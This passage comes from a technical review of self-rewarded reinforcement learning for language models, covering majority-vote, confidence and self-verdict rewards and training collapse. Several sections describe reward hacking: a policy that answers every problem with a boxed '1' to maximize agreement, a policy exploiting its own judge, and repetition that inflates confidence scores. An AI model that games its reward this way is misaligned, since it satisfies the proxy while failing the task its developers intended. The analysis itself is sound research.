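Generation training may also be an easy baseline to match. With majority voting on MATH-500, the 1.5B model scored 52.2 percent before training, 54.2 after generation training and 55.2 after verification training. Qwen2.5 models have gained more than that from random rewards, so a run with random labels would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from learning to verify. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised average solving scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points over generation training alone.

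### What the policy needs instead

An external reward works only if the policy has some chance of producing a correct answer, as the equation of Rad and colleagues showed. A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, although samplers that discard unlikely tokens can have that effect. In practice, the first success can take too long. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, so the software has to visit the prompt about 125 times on average to find one. Many training runs never visit a prompt that often. According to *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stalls if $Gp$, the expected number of successes per group, is far below one on most prompts. In the paper's experiments with 64,000 prompts and eight attempts at a time, many prompts went without a correct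 answer for long stretches, especially with a weaker model.

GRPO also needs scores that differ within a group. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that if the success rate is between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83.2 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the probability of such a mixed group to choose training prompts. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts, which left much of the training set in what the paper calls the dead zone.

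*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO across many checkpoints and finds a strong negative correlation between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt fails ($r = -0.86$). The correlation doesn't show how much these failures harm performance, because a weaker model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. The model received a list of the connections in a graph and had to give the path from the central node to a named end point. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, all starting from the center. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path, and training it with a variant of GRPO brought no improvement. Three methods that should cope better with rare rewards also failed. One estimates the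 value of each intermediate step, another rewards progress as measured by a second model, and the third encourages at least one success among several attempts. All four methods worked on a smaller graph, where the model succeeded about 20 percent of the time before training.

Better feedback on the failed attempts did not help either. For the method that measures progress, Prakash and Buvanesh tried second models that could solve the hard task 65 or 85 percent of the time. These gave a usable score on at least half of the steps, but the policy still never found a correct path, and its answers often degenerated into repeated text. They suspect that the second models were too unlike the policy. They also had to write their own versions of several methods, so some of the failures may be due to their implementations.

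The model did learn when half of the training set was easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. It learned to solve these first and then the hard ones, with the same algorithm and the same right-or-wrong reward. But the easy problems had to exercise the right skill. When Prakash and Buvanesh used graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. When they used branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching.

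GRPO needs scores to differ within a group because of its baseline, but not every policy-gradient method has this requirement. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave each wrong answer a score of −1 and did not subtract the group's mean, so eight failures still pushed the policy away from all eight answers. On average, this push raises $p$, the probability of a correct answer. The probabilities of all wrong answers sum to $1-p$, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over wrong answers is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, and penalizing them moves the parameters along $+\nabla p/(1-p)$. But $\nabla p$ equals $p$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over correct answers, so the useful part of the push is tiny when success is rare and zero when it is impossible.

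Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Many of these problems probably had a low but nonzero chance of success, since eight failures in a row are likely even at a success rate of 5 percent.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

If training can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, it may do no more than make those answers more reliable. Researchers call this sharpening, and since 2025 they have disputed whether RLVR does anything else. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solve more problems than their base models when both get a few attempts, but fewer when both get tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves rather than extends the range of problems a base model can solve. The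 pattern still appears in recent models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and by this measure the trained models do better at every $k$. However, the measure depends on checking the reasoning reliably, which is harder than comparing an answer with a key.

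Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. A problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on it can't raise pass@256 but can still make the policy's answers less varied. In their main run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6. Over the same run, the policy became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

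Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 1 in 500 fails all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues' remedy, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, also gives only modest evidence that training adds new abilities. The trained model's pass@256 equals the base model's on one hard benchmark and exceeds it by 0.2 points on another. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30.

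Training could plausibly go further by improving the separate steps of a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can do this on problems simple enough to solve, and that the model can then combine the steps into solutions it could not produce before. For example, a model that gets each of ten independent steps right half the time will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it will complete all ten about 60 percent of the time, without learning any new steps. The graph experiment of Prakash and Buvanesh fits this account, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes a related case for ordering problems by difficulty. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites ProRL, a project that trained for much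 longer than usual and reported solving problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write each answer but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing the tokens at these positions, about 4 percent of the total, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone recovered 35 percent of the gain.

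Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening literally, by sampling from the base model's distribution over whole answers raised to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much likelier. This raised scores by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, though the sampler often ran out of space there before giving a final answer. The trained model therefore makes a few choices that the base model tends not to make, rather than just exaggerating the base model's preferences. After those choices, the base model can write most of the text itself.

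Bangera and Gupta favor the sharpening explanation because their model could already solve 94.5 percent of the problems before training when given 256 attempts. But that figure rose to 96.9 percent during training, whereas Yue and colleagues reported a decline.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve, though it loses some rare solutions. A smaller number of problems become newly solvable, most clearly when the training data includes easier problems that require the same skills. The dispute is about what the policy can generate, and neither side's account requires the policy to recognize a correct answer.

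### Why sampling helps although it adds no information

Developers can train a policy on human preferences offline or online. In offline training, they use a fixed set of comparisons directly, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In online training, they fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to score new answers from the policy. Online training usually works better, which is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none.

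Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policies. The proof treats a policy as a kind of reward model whose score for an answer is the log-probability the policy gives it. The result holds if these scores can express exactly the same preferences as the separate reward models and optimization is perfect.

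In practice, online training did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia models to summarize text and had GPT-4o compare the results with summaries written by people. Online and offline training used the same comparisons, starting model, loss function and settings. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. According to the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the 1.4B model's summaries won 49.7 percent of comparisons after offline training and 52.2 percent after a second pass over the data. Online training from the same starting point reached 56.1 percent. Online training on top of the offline policy reached 59.3 percent, without any new human data.

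Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the advantage of online training over offline training, and none fully accounts for it. The labels on fresh samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, so it is unclear why those samples would be valuable in themselves. Both versions used the same penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which counts against the idea that offline training fails to keep the policy close to it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, so extra samples probably don't help by making the optimization easier. Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data. Reward models did cope better with unfamiliar answers, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves open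 why a reward model learns more from the same data.

The explanation that survived is that the rule for scoring an answer is often simpler than the rule for writing one. In the maze that Swamy and colleagues mention, a few examples are enough to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through walls, but a policy that learns the route directly needs examples showing which way to turn at every point. A neural network tends to learn simple functions from less data, so the reward model learns a simple scoring rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline training must choose among all policies that fit the comparisons, including many that no simple scoring rule would favor.

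This predicts that online training will lose its advantage when scoring is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as scoring, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model isn't given. A reward model would need the reference to score summaries accurately, and a policy that had the reference could copy it. Online training changed the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline training raised it to 0.358.

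Both results fit the explanation, but each change had other effects that could also account for its result. Two-word summaries leave little room for one sample to be better than another, and a reward model without access to the reference may be too inaccurate to help. The theory also implies that the advantage disappears with enough data, but in the experiments it stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset still being too small. All of this evidence comes from one family of small models, and most of it from one task.

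The explanation depends on how easily a network can learn to verify from a given set of examples, and it doesn't require the policy to be a good judge. In these experiments the judge was a separate network, although it started from the same model as the policy. When Swamy and colleagues used the offline policy's own probabilities to predict which of two summaries people preferred, they got less accurate predictions than the reward model gave. Training with the reward model still improved that policy.

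## Rewards from agreement and confidence

A policy can learn from an answer key even if it judges its own answers no better than chance. Without a key, the reward has to come from the policy itself. Most attempts have used either how often the policy's answers agree with each other or how much probability it assigns them, without asking the policy whether an answer is correct.

### Voting on the answer

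To compute the majority-vote reward for a prompt, the software samples $N$ answers, extracts the final result from each, and finds the most common one, $\hat a$. It then scores each answer by

$$r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{ans}(y_i) = \hat a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and training continues as it would with a key. Shafayat and colleagues call the method Self-Rewarded Training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, developed it at about the same time under the name test-time reinforcement learning. Self-Rewarded Training mostly uses an ordinary training set and tests the policy on other problems. TTRL trains on a benchmark's own questions, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on those same questions. ("Majority" is a loose term here, since the winning answer only has to be the most common one.)

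The gains can be large. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. The MATH-500 score was close to that of a run trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Random rewards also improve this model, so the result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative. Its MATH-500 score rose from 48.6 to 63.7 percent, but its AIME score rose only from 4.6 to 10.0 percent, a gain of fewer than two of the 30 problems.

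### When the majority is wrong

On any single prompt, the vote rewards either all the correct answers and no others, or only wrong answers. For example, if three of eight answers are correct and the five wrong ones all differ, the correct answer wins the vote, so the TPR is 1, the FPR is 0 and $J$ is 1. If four of the five wrong answers agree, their answer wins instead, so the TPR is 0, the FPR is 4/5 and $J$ is −0.8. GRPO then gives the four matching wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the three correct ones −1.

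An average over prompts can hide this. Suppose six of eight answers to one question are correct, while on another question two of eight are correct and five share the same mistake. Pooled over both questions, the vote accepts six of the eight correct answers and five of the eight wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.125 and the reward looks weakly useful. But $J$ is 1 on the first question and about −0.83 on the second. If training strengthens the winning answer until no other remains, the policy will always solve the first question and never the second, and its average accuracy will still be 50 percent, as it was before training.

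Zuo and colleagues report that at the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards matched those based on the answer key. They attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer that differs from the wrong majority still correctly gets zero, and they treat the high reward accuracy as a reliable basis for training. This figure also needs careful reading, because only about 13 percent of the model's answers were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about 87 percent. On the problems where the vote was wrong, it rewarded only wrong answers.

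The variety of wrong answers may limit the damage. The most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the untrained model's outputs, so on a hard problem the winning answer may change from one vote to the next, and the updates towards different wrong answers may partly cancel out.

A majority vote can be wrong because of bad luck in sampling or because the policy favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for questions with two possible answers. If the policy answers correctly with probability 0.6, a vote among nine samples is wrong 27 percent of the time and a vote among 65 only about 5 percent. If that probability is 0.4, the vote is right 27 percent of the time with nine samples and about 5 percent with 65, so extra samples make a wrong result more likely. Wang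 and colleagues conclude that a policy generally cannot detect its preference for a wrong answer without outside supervision.

This limits what better voting rules can do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, because voting on scattered answers can amplify noise. That should reduce sampling errors, but a policy that gives the same wrong answer in most samples would still be rewarded for it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote discards all minority answers, including correct ones. Keeping them preserves more information, but the policy still has no independent way to tell which are correct.

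### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes, so they don't need final answers that a program can extract and compare, as majority voting does. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares four such rewards with majority voting. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $U$ is the uniform distribution over all tokens, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens.

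| Reward | Score for answer $y$ | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Sequence entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Repetitive text |
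| Probability | $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Very short answers |

Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and token entropy measures how concentrated it is. Neither depends directly on which token the sampler draws, although each draw changes later distributions. The last two rewards use the probabilities of the drawn tokens. Sequence entropy gets its name because its average over the policy's answers, before division by length, is minus the entropy of the distribution over whole answers.

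The formulas explain some of the failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. The probability reward therefore favours short answers regardless of their content. Taking the logarithm and dividing by length removes this bias, since both answers then score −0.105. But the model can easily raise this score by repeating itself. If it adds another hundred tokens that each have a probability of 0.99, the longer answer's score improves to about −0.058.

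Like yes-or-no verdicts, these graded scores are informative only if they favour the correct answers to a prompt. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards are informative only if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question. The survey also warns that prolonged training may make the model overconfident and stop it from using the transition words that help it reason. In writing tasks, high probability is a poor sign of quality. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) notes that confidence rewards push models towards common, formulaic text.

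### What repeated updates converge to

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the policy, making answers it already favours more likely. Their theorem covers majority voting. Suppose the reward stays fixed during an update and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move. The best new policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the majority answer has a share $s$ of the probability, its new share is

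$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{s\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-s)}.$$

With $s = 0.40$ and $\beta = 1$, the numerator is $0.40 \times 2.718 \approx 1.087$, so $s' = 1.087/1.687 \approx 0.64$. A real gradient step covers only part of this distance, so one update can reach at most 0.64. Repeating the full update gives 0.83 and then 0.93. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e$.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the possible distance. The majority answer's share $s$ then converges to 1. Once the remaining share $1-s$ is small, each update multiplies it by at most about $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. The faster rate in the theorem's statement, $e^{-1/\beta}$, applies only if every update covers the full distance.

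To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. Within 50 steps, the majority answer's share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent, and that answer did not change. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, so its votes are less stable. The researchers give only a proof sketch for most of the other rewards, and it does not cover self-certainty.

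The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the current policy, so the penalty resets with each update. If it were measured from the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice, the choice of reference model makes little difference because developers use very small penalty weights. With $\beta = 0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so the limit is practically 1. When He and colleagues added a penalty of this size to majority-vote training, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no penalty.

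The theorem does not depend on whether answers are correct. If training sharpened the policy on each problem independently, its final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which its initial majority answer was correct. That share is usually higher than the policy's initial pass@1, so accuracy would rise and then level off. In real runs, accuracy sometimes exceeds this prediction and sometimes falls short of it.

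TTRL can make a model's single answers more accurate than a vote among its answers before training. According to He and colleagues, a vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8 percent of the time before TTRL, while single answers were right 68.1 percent of the time afterward. They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the scores after training are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition. Whichever benchmark was used, He and colleagues take the result as evidence that training improved the model's ability and not only its consistency.

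Part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the software cut answers off at 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2 percent were correct.

### Rise and fall

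Other runs end far below the limit. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per problem on each of three datasets: 12,000 MATH problems, 919 AIME problems from earlier years, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder competition problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. On MATH and the older AIME problems, training with the majority-vote reward essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with an answer key.

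On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in the run trained with the answer key. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with the key kept improving. The self-trained model reached about 75 percent of that run's final performance. By step 1,200 it was answering every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. Its answers agreed perfectly, so the reward was close to its maximum. Training on MATH for more than two passes also caused a collapse, as did training Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO.

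A policy that ends up answering 1 to everything breaks the theorem's first assumption, because its majority answer has changed on nearly every problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3 models' majority answers declined steadily during training before performance dropped sharply. Training became stable when the researchers used an answer key to exclude problems with wrong majority answers, which suggests that those problems were the main cause of collapse.

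He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tuned each of the five rewards separately, varying the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the batch size for updates and the KL penalty. Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable and could complete one pass over the data without collapsing. Under majority voting, runs with 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed the pass. More answers make each vote more reliable, but they also seem to speed up the sharpening. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

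### Why collapse needs many problems

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the size of the training set. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 problems, and each run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds did not change either outcome.

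With 32 problems, the model trains on each one 600 times. It soon gives the same answer to a problem every time, so all advantages become zero and the problem stops affecting training. With 16,384 problems, the model trains on most of them only once, so it can raise its reward on the next problem only through changes that carry over between problems, such as a general preference for the answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why training on small sets is stable.

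Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns the idea into a mathematical model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that shared effect. If a problem's first answer has probability $p$ and three samples vote, the average push on a problem trained alone is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which strengthens whichever answer is ahead. With many problems,

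$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second does not, because every problem contributes to $v$.

If half the problems favour each answer, $\overline{F}$ starts at zero. Random sampling then tilts $v$ slightly towards one answer. The tilt grows as long as the problems are undecided, which here means that the favoured answer has a probability below about 0.79. Once they are more decided than that, the tilt shrinks. The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the tilt can flip them. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems,

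$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $F_0$ the size of the push on each problem at the start, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ the largest possible push. In Ding's simulations, the change came when $\lambda^2 N \ln(F^*/F_0)$ reached about 2.6. For problems that start with a 62 to 38 preference, that is about 500 problems if $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 125 if $\lambda = 0.2$.

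Ding also tested the explanation by training a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, restoring it caused collapse to return, and collapse grew with the size of the training set. Predictions based on the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed. The experiment supports the explanation, but it can't establish the critical size for a full-scale language model.

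The mechanism also fits an earlier result. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selecting problems by the model's accuracy in one run and by the share of answers that agreed with the majority in the other. Neither run collapsed in three passes over the data. The model usually clearly favours one answer to such problems from the start, so a shared bias has little chance to grow.

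### Gains from wrong majorities

Changes that carry over between problems can also be useful. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the sequence-entropy reward in 25 runs, each on a single MATH-500 problem. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Training corrected this answer in two runs and made it wrong in one. In the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it.

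They then trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the model then solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, these were the same two problems whose greedy answers training had corrected in the first experiment. The model's most confident answers to them were already mostly correct, so these problems were unusually likely to benefit from sharpening.

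A larger test used 32 DAPO problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the vote. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

One explanation is that the model learns to be more decisive across problems. Suppose training on a problem whose majority answer is wrong causes the model to square the probabilities of its answers to other problems and rescale them. If the correct answer to another problem has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.25 each, the correct answer rises to 0.67. A misleading reward on one problem can therefore still improve results on others where the correct answer is already the most probable. The model may also have learned to finish its answers or format them properly. A run with random rewards would have helped separate these effects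 from those that any training has on this model.

### Is collapse unavoidable?

He et al. call collapse a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem, because tuning only postponed it. Shafayat et al. give a theoretical reason to expect collapse. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible majority-vote reward, the same reward as a policy that solves every problem correctly.

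That argument applies only while the vote comes from the policy being trained. Shafayat and colleagues also used the untrained model's majority answers as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with fresh votes. With a fixed key, a model that answers 1 to everything is rewarded only on problems where the untrained model's majority answer was 1. The key still contains wrong majority answers, but they can't spread to other problems.

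Early stopping also works. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, and a validation set of 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find the peak. Unlike using fixed majority answers or selecting easy problems by vote share, early stopping requires correct answers for the validation problems, so the method is no longer fully self-supplied.

Test-time training avoids collapse by using few questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then stayed level, and AIME 2024 scores also improved. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse on AIME 2024, but on their test sets training gave only a limited improvement over a majority vote among the untrained model's answers.

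Even the tuning experiments are less uniform than the conclusion suggests, since He and colleagues report that self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse, though it brought little improvement. The evidence supports the narrower claim that collapse is likely when a policy keeps training on its own current votes over a large supply of problems. Preventing collapse does not correct a wrong majority answer, and none of these remedies has been shown to produce improvement that continues indefinitely. He and colleagues therefore look to rewards based on checking an answer, which they tried on arithmetic puzzles.

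### Collapse as a measurement

Models differ widely in how soon they collapse under the majority-vote reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while another 1.5B Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout. He et al. propose choosing which model to train with an answer key by comparing their Model Collapse Steps, the step at which each model's reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. This threshold makes sense because a policy that agrees on a wrong answer to nearly every problem gets almost every reward wrong.

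Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from a full pass of training with the answer key. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring this step for all seven models took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all with the answer key.

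The correlation is based on only seven models. Under the faster settings, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. In two other comparisons, the smaller model of a family lasted longer than the larger one, which is odd if the measure reflects how much a model already knows.

He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy as agreement with the answer key's rewards. A version without an answer key would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in the majority-vote reward. That reward also approaches 1 when a model settles on correct answers, so researchers would also have to check that the model is not giving the same answer to different problems.

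## Rewards from the model's own verdicts

A model can also supply its own reward by grading its answers. The policy first answers a question. The training software then gives it a second prompt containing the question and the answer, with an instruction to judge whether the answer is correct, and sets the reward from the verdict.

Unlike a majority vote, the model's own verdicts can work as a reward even when the most common answer is wrong. A judge that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones still favours the correct answers, however few they are. This requires $J$ to be positive on the policy's own answers to the same question.

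The best-known early version is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model score its own answers to general instructions and then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, another method from 2024, a frozen copy of the model rated the answers. Later researchers tried this kind of training on mathematics and logic, where they could check the model's verdicts against an answer key.

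### Variations on the loop

The reward can be a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a correct answer and 0.90 for a wrong one. If the software takes the more likely word as the verdict, it accepts both answers and the policy learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses the logarithm of the probability instead. The correct answer scores −0.01 and the wrong one −0.11, so training still favours the correct one.

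The judge can be the current policy, which changes during training, or a frozen copy. A frozen judge cannot get worse, but the policy can still move towards answers that the judge scores wrongly. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even a comprehensive fixed reward system for creative writing and role-play became unreliable as the policy trained against it, so they have an agent revise the system during training.

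Developers can also use the verdicts to build a dataset instead of rewarding each new answer directly. They either fine-tune the model on the answers it accepted or pair accepted with rejected answers for offline training with DPO. This training is no longer strictly on-policy, but it makes compute-intensive judging practical, with dozens of verdicts on each answer.

### Countdown puzzles

He and colleagues tested verdict rewards on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, one solution is 3 × 7 + 8. Checking an expression is easier than finding one. The judging prompt contained only the numbers, the target and the final expression, so persuasive reasoning could not affect the verdict.

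The paper is unclear about what set the reward. One sentence suggests that a program with the correct scoring rule computed it, while another calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". The second reading is almost certainly right, because reward accuracy, measured against the program, fell during training. It could not have fallen if the program had set the reward. The program seems to have supplied the reward only in a comparison run and to have been used for measurement in the others.

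The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Both reached much higher accuracy with verdict rewards than with the sequence-entropy reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50 percent. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the judge, and see the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve puzzles.

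The recovery is weak evidence, because reward accuracy can rise without any change in the judge. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.6 has a reward accuracy of 50 percent when a fifth of the answers are correct and 70 percent when three-fifths are. The share of correct expressions, as measured by the program, kept rising throughout, which is better evidence.

Success also depended on the judging prompt. One prompt listed four checks and instructed the model to answer "True" if the expression passed them all. The other instructed the model to be a strict verifier, not to look for its own solution, and to reject any invalid expression before checking the arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the stricter prompt, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both. The instruction-tuned model started above 60 percent, higher than the base model's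 final score, and ended above 80 percent.

He and colleagues conclude that following instructions is the key to self-verification. That is plausible, though the two models differ in more than their ability to follow instructions. Some of the base model's gain may also come from better formatting, since the stricter prompt rejects missing and malformed expressions. A run that rewarded every valid expression, right or wrong, would have shown how much of the gain came from formatting.

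He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward and argue that external rewards stay reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but in their experiment the evaluator was the policy itself, whose parameters were changing during training.

### Grade-school mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was the log-probability the current policy assigned to "yes" in reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent and stayed close to that of a run trained with the answer key.

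Much of this rise may come from better formatting. The program that measures accuracy can read an answer only if the model puts it in a box, and the judging prompt includes the extracted answer and instructs the judge to mark unreadable answers incorrect. A jump from 30 to 90 percent in a short run suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems but didn't format its answers correctly. The model learned the same format in the answer-key run, so the match between the two runs doesn't show that the judge was good at detecting wrong arithmetic.

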